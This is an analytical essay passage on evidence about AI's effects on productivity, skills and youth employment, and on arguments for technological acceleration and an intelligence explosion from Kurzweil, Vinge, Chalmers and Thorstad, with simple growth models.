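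Later trials also found that results vary by task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants. It made them faster and better at tasks within its abilities. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Becker and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI but believed that it had sped them up. The trial was small and used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity figures.

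### Loss of skill

Two studies suggest that people can lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when AI does part of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain some of the fall.

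Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students who had none, but scored 17 per cent lower than them on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm. The harm therefore seems to depend on how people use the tool, and designers can reduce it.

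Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people with a calculator regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. The loss matters more with AI systems that still make mistakes, because the person losing the skill is often the one who is supposed to catch those mistakes.

### Writing more software

Software developers have taken up AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone, so augmentation should show most clearly in their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

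The company roughly met the target. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. About 12 per cent came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

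Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be smaller, and two other statistical methods give lower figures. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average. Even with unlimited spending, the gain in the company's older code was small and statistically uncertain.

The typical pull request also nearly doubled in size, so the developers were not simply padding the count with trivial changes. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too, and the company coped largely by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to reverse more of their changes than before. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality,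 though this measure could miss slower damage.

Open-source projects may have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Such requests from contributors with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Completed pull requests do not always lead to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but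 published only 30 per cent more releases, which are finished versions that users can install. The researchers also studied four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Software passes through several stages, and faster coding achieves little if people still have to review, combine and release the results at their old pace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At zero, neither could replace the other at all, and at a very high value they would be interchangeable, so 0.25 means that AI still depends heavily on people.

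Weak links keep software output from rising by the 180 per cent some hoped for, but they are good for workers. An extra hour of human effort is valuable while that effort is the bottleneck, and Andreessen's argument about marginal productivity holds only under that condition. The condition may not last, since the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months.

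### Young workers

Evidence on jobs is harder to interpret, because employers hire and fire for many reasons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. AI has not caused mass unemployment so far.

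Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. The fall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. In the joint analysis of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude in each occupation, young workers' employment fell where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them. Where users treated it more as a collaborator, employment did not fall in the same way, and it tended to grow among workers over 40.

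This looks like replacement of the young and augmentation of the experienced, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown that AI caused it, and their own checks give several grounds for doubt:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Allowing for this cuts the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs from 18 to 9 percentage points. Education may be a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or it may be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks.
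- Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic and began to lose that lead well before ChatGPT. The decline has since gone far below the old level, however, so a return to normal can't explain all of it.
- In national survey data for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs is only 2.2 percentage points, which could be chance, against 13.2 in the payroll sample.
- Lambert and Schindler (2026), who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link between AI and junior hiring weakens once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same analysis on the payroll data and still found a link with AI.

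SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. A fault in the payroll data is therefore a less likely explanation. But ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, so if hiring slowed earlier in 2022, something else must have started the slowdown.

Augmentation has not failed the employment test for workers in general, but it may be failing for young people in jobs where AI does the work for its users. The gap kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later, which makes this harder to dismiss. The evidence would be firmer if employment or pay also fell among experienced workers, in occupations where output was rising, and at firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their other troubles. That combination does not appear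 in any of these studies.

The gains for experienced workers may not last if companies hire fewer young ones. Employers seem to need fewer beginners for the routine work that used to justify hiring them. Earlier studies of writing and customer support might have encouraged employers to hire more beginners, because they found that AI helped the least experienced workers most. Today's senior developers learned to judge code partly by doing routine work, so companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually have fewer people who can check what the AI produces.

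## The claim that technological progress accelerates

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the pace of technological progress keeps rising, so that people in the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Most people assume that technology will keep improving at about its recent pace. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view and considers it the most important mistake that forecasters make.

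Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade of the twenty-first century counts at the rate it ends with, the first brings 20 years of progress at the rate in 2000, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives about 20 for the whole twentieth century. These totals hold if the rate does double every decade, but "rate of progress" has no agreed unit, so most of the evidence concerns things that people can count, such as calculations per second or the dates of inventions.

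### How the law is supposed to work

Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which people use each generation of tools to make the next, as engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Success then attracts money, which speeds up the loop. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its yearly revenue exceeded a trillion dollars.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method approaches its limits. He argues that a new method then takes over and starts another S-curve. He calls this change a paradigm shift, and he thinks a long enough series of S-curves adds up to one continuing exponential.

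Computing is Kurzweil's best example. He counts five methods of computing since 1890: the electromechanical calculators of that year's American census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

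### Six epochs and two dates

Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe by where information is stored and processed:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
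4. Technology, with information in hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, which begins the Singularity.
6. The spread of intelligence through the matter and energy of the universe.

The first four of Kurzweil's six epochs describe the past and the last two are forecasts, so the scheme by itself gives no evidence that the fifth will follow the fourth. Kurzweil bases his dates on estimates of computing power. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives the brain 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains by about 2049. He thinks an error in the brain estimate hardly matters, because if computing power doubles every year, a brain ten times as powerful would delay the date by only a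 little more than three years.

Kurzweil admitted that hardware alone was not enough. He thought the most promising source of software was the brain, which researchers would scan in ever finer detail and copy, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. But researchers could scan the brain in more detail and still not understand how it works, so his forecast about software has weaker support than his forecast about hardware.

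Kurzweil combined the two and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes a much bolder version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. It also quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold in 2045 by merging with machines. He has kept both dates for two decades. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 sequel, finds him more confident than ever.

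An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so it has no point at which growth suddenly turns explosive. Kurzweil often says that technology has reached such a point, which he calls the "knee of the curve", but the apparent bend moves if someone redraws the graph on a different vertical scale. He concedes that growth will remain finite throughout. His date for the Singularity, 2045, therefore marks the point on a smooth curve at which he judges that unaided people could no longer keep up.

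### The equations

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, because people who know more build better machines. He also assumes that people add to *W* at a rate proportional to *V*, because better machines help them learn faster. Together these give

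d*W*/d*t* = *cW*

which means that knowledge grows each year by a fixed fraction, *c*, of what people already know. The solution is

*W* = *W*₀ × e^(*ct*)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth. If *c* is 0.1 a year, knowledge doubles about every seven years.

Kurzweil then adds the money. Let *N* be the resources that people devote to computing, and suppose that these grow exponentially too, at a rate *g*:

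d*W*/d*t* = *cNW*, where *N* = *N*₀ × e^(*gt*)

The solution is now

*W* = *W*₀ × exp[(*cN*₀/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)]

where exp[*x*] means e to the power *x*. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so this is double exponential growth. If knowledge grows by 10 per cent a year at first and resources double every decade, it will be growing by 20 per cent a year after ten years and by 40 per cent after twenty.

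Kurzweil made a slip in his algebra. The formula he printed reduces to a constant raised to the power *t*², so its growth rate rises linearly. The correct solution is the double exponential he wanted, so the slip doesn't damage his argument.

He checked the model against 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The curve he fitted to them was

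calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this formula, the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and fourteen and a half months in 2000, and it should be about ten and a half months in 2026.

### What the equations assume

Kurzweil defends the link between knowledge and computing power as conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. He gives no similar defence of the assumption that learning speeds up in exact proportion to computing power, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose that

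d*W*/d*t* = *cW*^*p*

When *p* is 1, the value Kurzweil chose, growth is exponential. When *p* is below 1, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last. At ½, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. When *p* is above 1, for example 2, knowledge becomes infinite on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The assumption about money can hold only for a while. If the computer industry's trillion dollars grew by 20 per cent a year from 2005, it would reach about 100 trillion by 2030, roughly the output of the world economy. After that, spending on computing could grow no faster than the economy. A singularitarian can reply that computers will make the economy grow much faster, but then the argument depends on a further forecast.

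The best-known evidence against the model comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. According to Fisher and Severini, the economists found that the marginal value of research had fallen across many sectors, including farming and cancer research, and that research productivity might be halving about every 13 years. In Kurzweil's equation, this would mean that *c* halves every 13 years. Resources would then have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, to offset the difficulty of finding new ideas and keep growth at a constant rate. Progress would be exponential rather than double exponential. If resources grew more slowly, progress would slow down.

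This evidence doesn't refute every form of acceleration. Resources can grow by more than 5.5 per cent a year, and a machine that did research could add to them cheaply. But the evidence does mean that better tools have not by themselves made research easier, which the original feedback loop required. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which new bottlenecks arise faster than innovations, at the same rate or more slowly, and only the third leads to a Singularity.

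### Choosing the milestones

For the period before computers, Kurzweil relies on lists of important events. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales, on which each step is a factor of ten. The points fall in a fairly straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

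Much of this pattern follows from how the chart is drawn. If something happened a thousand years ago and the next event on the list is also in the past, the gap between them must be under a thousand years. The gaps therefore have to shrink towards the present, whatever happened in history. People also divide the recent past more finely. They count the computer and the personal computer as separate events, but nobody can list the small improvements that early humans made to stone tools in any one century.

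Kurzweil answers that the line doesn't depend on his own choices, because he found the same trend when he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This refutes the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but the bias towards the recent past remains because all the compilers were looking back from about the same moment.

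The physicist Theodore Modis merged the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also plots. One of them is an asteroid collision. The asteroid may have changed the course of evolution, but life did not produce it by building on an earlier stage. If such accidents fit the line as closely as inventions do, the line can't be good evidence for the feedback loop that is supposed to explain it.

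### The slowing of chips

The evidence from computing is much better, because anyone can measure speed and price. Kurzweil explained in 2001 that shrinking transistors let twice as many fit on a chip and made them run faster, because electrons had less far to travel. The gains in speed largely stopped soon afterwards. In 2005 he wrote that current chips ran at a few gigahertz, or billions of operations per second, and expected molecular circuits to reach trillions. Ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz. Bloom and his colleagues treat the end of Moore's law as one sign of a general slowdown in technology.

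Kurzweil can fairly say that he predicted the end of Moore's law, but carbon nanotubes, the replacement he expected, have not displaced silicon. Chip makers instead gained much of their extra computing power by having many circuits calculate at once, as in the graphics processors used to train AI systems. That could count as a sixth paradigm, but Kurzweil's law is hard to disprove if any later improvement can count as the next paradigm.

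By Kurzweil's own figures, computing performance has doubled about once a year since 2001, as he expected. In 2001 he counted slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War. The New Republic gives a gain of 20 quadrillion times over 80 years, or about 54 doublings. The difference is about 22 doublings in 23 years. However, the two counts may not measure quite the same thing, and they are too rough to show whether the doubling time is still getting shorter, as the double exponential requires.

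### How the forecasts turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for several years, including 2009 and 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he later graded 108 of his predictions for 2009 and marked 89 "entirely correct". The article calls the scoring of his predictions difficult and contentious. Nine volunteers who independently graded his predictions for 2009 judged 42 per cent true or weakly true, even though they allowed until 2011 for the predictions to come true.

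The predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a larger group of assessors judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on the rest. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eye and that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

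These scores have no proper baseline, because nobody has graded other forecasters of 1999 in the same way, and most futurists avoid giving dates. Kurzweil may also be right about many things but too early. His errors do suggest that forecasting computing power does little to predict what people will do with it, because engineers have to turn the power into products and customers have to want them. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten. No such drug had reached patients by 2013, and today's weight-loss drugs work largely by making people eat less.

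He did much better on language. In 2001 he expected neural networks to learn from written documents and eventually to read all the world's literature, which resembles how companies now train large language models. According to The New Republic, he remarks in the 2024 book that an AI has to play dumb to pass for a human. His forecast for the Turing test therefore looks good. His prediction that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 is much more demanding and still open.

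In March 1993, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks such predictions, marks this one incorrect because the period ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* gives a more favorable assessment, noting that thirty years later the idea was no longer limited to speculators. The website is right about the thirty years, but Vinge also gave 2030 as an outer limit, and that date has not yet passed.

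### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence of acceleration comes from tests of AI systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It uses these times to estimate a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

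In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon. The recent estimates are all shorter than the long-run figure, so progress on this measure has sped up.

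METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest estimate is a minimum. In March 2026 it corrected its model, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Many jobs require more reliability than a 50 per cent success rate. Success on well-defined tasks with clear scoring may not carry over to the rest of an employee's work.

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by only about two years. From 16 hours in March 2026, it takes about seven doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At 89 days per doubling, models would get there around the end of 2027, and at 196 days around the end of 2029. A levelling-off would change the forecast far more, and none of the fitted lines can show whether one is coming.

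Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index shows one acceleration followed by fairly steady growth. Its points are not a natural unit like minutes or dollars, so steady growth in the index could be consistent with exponential growth in something else.

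METR's and Epoch's results are evidence against the prediction that AI would stall in 2025. But they cover only one technology over a few years, during which companies also spent much more on it. They can't show that progress in general doubles its pace every decade, or that it has done so since the origin of life.

### Why a fitted trend is not a law

In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days. When they cover less than 1 per cent of it, the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish. The story shows how easily people underestimate exponential growth. But the lily pads stop spreading at the shore, so their growth also follows an S-curve.

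The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. In the standard version, called the logistic curve, something grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *W*/*K*)

where *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below it. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth, which a few noisy measurements could easily hide. A good fit to past data therefore can't establish how high the ceiling is. A physical law also states the conditions under which it holds, whereas a fitted trend only summarises what happened while conditions stayed as they were. Moore's law held for decades because companies kept investing in smaller transistors and physics kept allowing them.

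Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's historical data, became one of his most persistent critics. He argues that competition and natural limits make S-curves the better model. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Modis's method has also produced a wrong forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini give the American figure as about 92 per cent and still rising.

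### Whether the Singularity is inevitable

Fisher and Severini draw a broader conclusion from such disputes. They argue that people who believe in a coming transformation rely on a philosophy of history more than on technical knowledge. In their account, such a person must answer three questions:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it?
- How far back should a forecaster look for trends?
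- Will growth be exponential, steady or stagnant?

Experts in machine learning have no special authority on the second question, and Fisher and Severini think none of the three questions has an answer that can be proven scientifically.

They separate a strong form of the belief from a weak one. Vinge and Kurzweil hold the strong form, that the transformation is inevitable. So does Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who in their view treats "technology" as if it followed a logic of its own. Bostrom holds the weak form, that the change is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. The strong form requires certainty on all three questions. Someone who gave each favourable answer an 80 per cent chance, and treated the answers as independent, would give all three together only about a 50 per cent chance.

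Fisher and Severini also warn that the belief that AGI is inevitable can help to fulfil itself, because companies and states that hold it will race to build AGI first. If so, AGI's arrival would result partly from their choices. People who cite inevitability as a reason not to slow down therefore have to show that those companies and states could not have chosen otherwise.

A singularitarian can answer part of this well. Whether a machine is "genuinely" intelligent matters little to someone who wants to know if it can do a year's work. The question about growth is also partly empirical. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini cited doubts that systems trained on human examples could do better than people, and fears that models trained on their own output would degrade. Both were reasonable worries, but METR's time horizons have since grown from about an hour, for a leading model of early 2025,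 to at least 16 hours. Measurements like these can support a forecast of the next two or three years without a theory of cosmic history.

Singularitarians can also fall back on the weak form, which Fisher and Severini concede is not impossible to defend. Under Yudkowsky's definition, they need only find the Singularity desirable and work towards it, so they lose little by giving up the claim that it is inevitable. Kurzweil loses more, because without the law his date of 2045 is an estimate based on a trend in computing and could be wrong by decades in either direction.

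## The claim that intelligent machines will build better ones

Singularitarians have another argument for acceleration, which requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines, not a trend that runs back to the origin of life. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) argued that an intelligence explosion would follow because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would therefore design better machines than people could, and so would its successors. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

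The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build, so it is not quite the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo calls it. If each improvement is smaller or takes longer than the one before, the machines may never get far beyond human ability.

### Why Vinge expected it to be fast

Vinge added a reason to expect rapid progress. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines running such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people had left the animals. He saw no reason why the machines wouldn't use that speed to create even more intelligent ones.

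Any of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence could start the process, since an improved human brain could also design its own successor. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware.

Vinge expected any ban on intelligent machines to fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Competition for these advantages explains why people would keep trying to build the machines, but it can't make the machines any better at research.

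Vinge also described what would happen without a runaway. Hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the complicated work of designing it. They would still have some very powerful computers, and probably a golden age. By his own account, then, the runaway depends heavily on whether machines can take over design work.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

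1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. Vinge thought such a decision could not last, but Chalmers leaves the question open.

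David Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise, that people will build human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he considered software the main obstacle, and said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

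The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did when Chalmers wrote. An opponent would have to argue that intelligence, or people's ability to create it, happens to reach its limit at about the human level.

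The third premise is the intelligence explosion. It requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers a case in which the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5. In that case, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

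One objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow by 10 per cent. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. Other abilities that correlate with it will then grow too. He finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy, so an explosion in programming ability would not necessarily improve everything that people care about.

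Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers become faster but no more intelligent. If machine researchers need two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before then, but Chalmers doubts that human thought is anywhere near those limits.

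### A simple model

One equation captures much of the disagreement. Let *A* be the capability of the systems doing the research, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*b*

where *k* sets the initial pace and *b* measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. It has the same form as the generalised version of Kurzweil's equation, but here the machines do the research. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, all three cases below begin at exactly the same speed.

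| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| *b* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| *b* = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last entry means that the model must fail before year 4. Within the model, *b* alone determines whether improvement is modest or explosive. After one year, the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, so early data may not reveal which one people are living through.

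A value above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast explosion either. When *b* exceeds 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/[*k*(*b* − 1)] years. With *k* still at 0.5, that is 4 years if *b* is 1.5 but 20 years if it is 1.1.

Two opposing effects determine *b*. More capable systems do more research, but each improvement may be harder to find. Suppose research effort is proportional to *A*, and the effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement grows as *A*^*q*. Then *b* is 2 − *q*. If improvements never get harder, *q* is 0 and *b* is 2. If their difficulty rises in proportion to capability, *q* is 1, *b* is 1 and growth is exponential. If difficulty rises faster than that, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

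The equation also assumes that researchers never run short of anything else. AI research needs computers to test ideas, and even a cleverer researcher may have to wait for an experiment to finish. Suppose the available computers allow *A* to rise by at most 2 a year. With *b* at 1.5, growth is explosive for about a year and a half and then hits the limit. By year 4, *A* is 7.6 instead of infinite, about what ordinary exponential growth would have given. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes such limits in a fuller model, with computing power, data, energy and capital as separate inputs and a physical limit on energy flow.

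### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is the most thorough attack on the explosion argument. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast and for as long as the argument claims.

Thorstad begins with how fast the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he is surely right about Bostrom's version. Chalmers's version needs less evidence because it allows decades for each step.

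Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research. Replacing the researchers with machines would not change this, because the remaining problems are themselves harder.

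Defenders of the explosion argument can accept all of this, because in the model growth can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided that *q* is below 1. The number of chip researchers did not grow whenever chips improved, but the number of AI systems doing research might, because a company with more efficient software can run more copies of them on the same machines. The evidence about drugs and chips therefore shows that *q* is above 0, which few people dispute, but not that it is above 1.

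Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the optimists. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth gets no faster, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can speed up thousands of times overnight. A singularitarian can reply that software might improve a great deal without new hardware, and that a tenfold acceleration would be dramatic enough. Both are fair points, but the second abandons the claim that improvement would be runaway.

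He also expects physical limits to slow growth. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits rule out endless growth, which Chalmers never claimed, but they don't show how far machines could surpass human intelligence.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling found that performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

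This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had conceded that his own argument works on some measures of intelligence and fails on others. Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially. METR's time horizons are now the best candidate, but companies also increased their spending steeply in those years, so the horizons don't show that intelligence grows as fast as computing power.

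Thorstad's best example of a trend that stopped is population growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom met the burden

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms seem right. The example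 shows that talent sometimes has large effects, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the thesis would still hold for the hundredth generation of machines.

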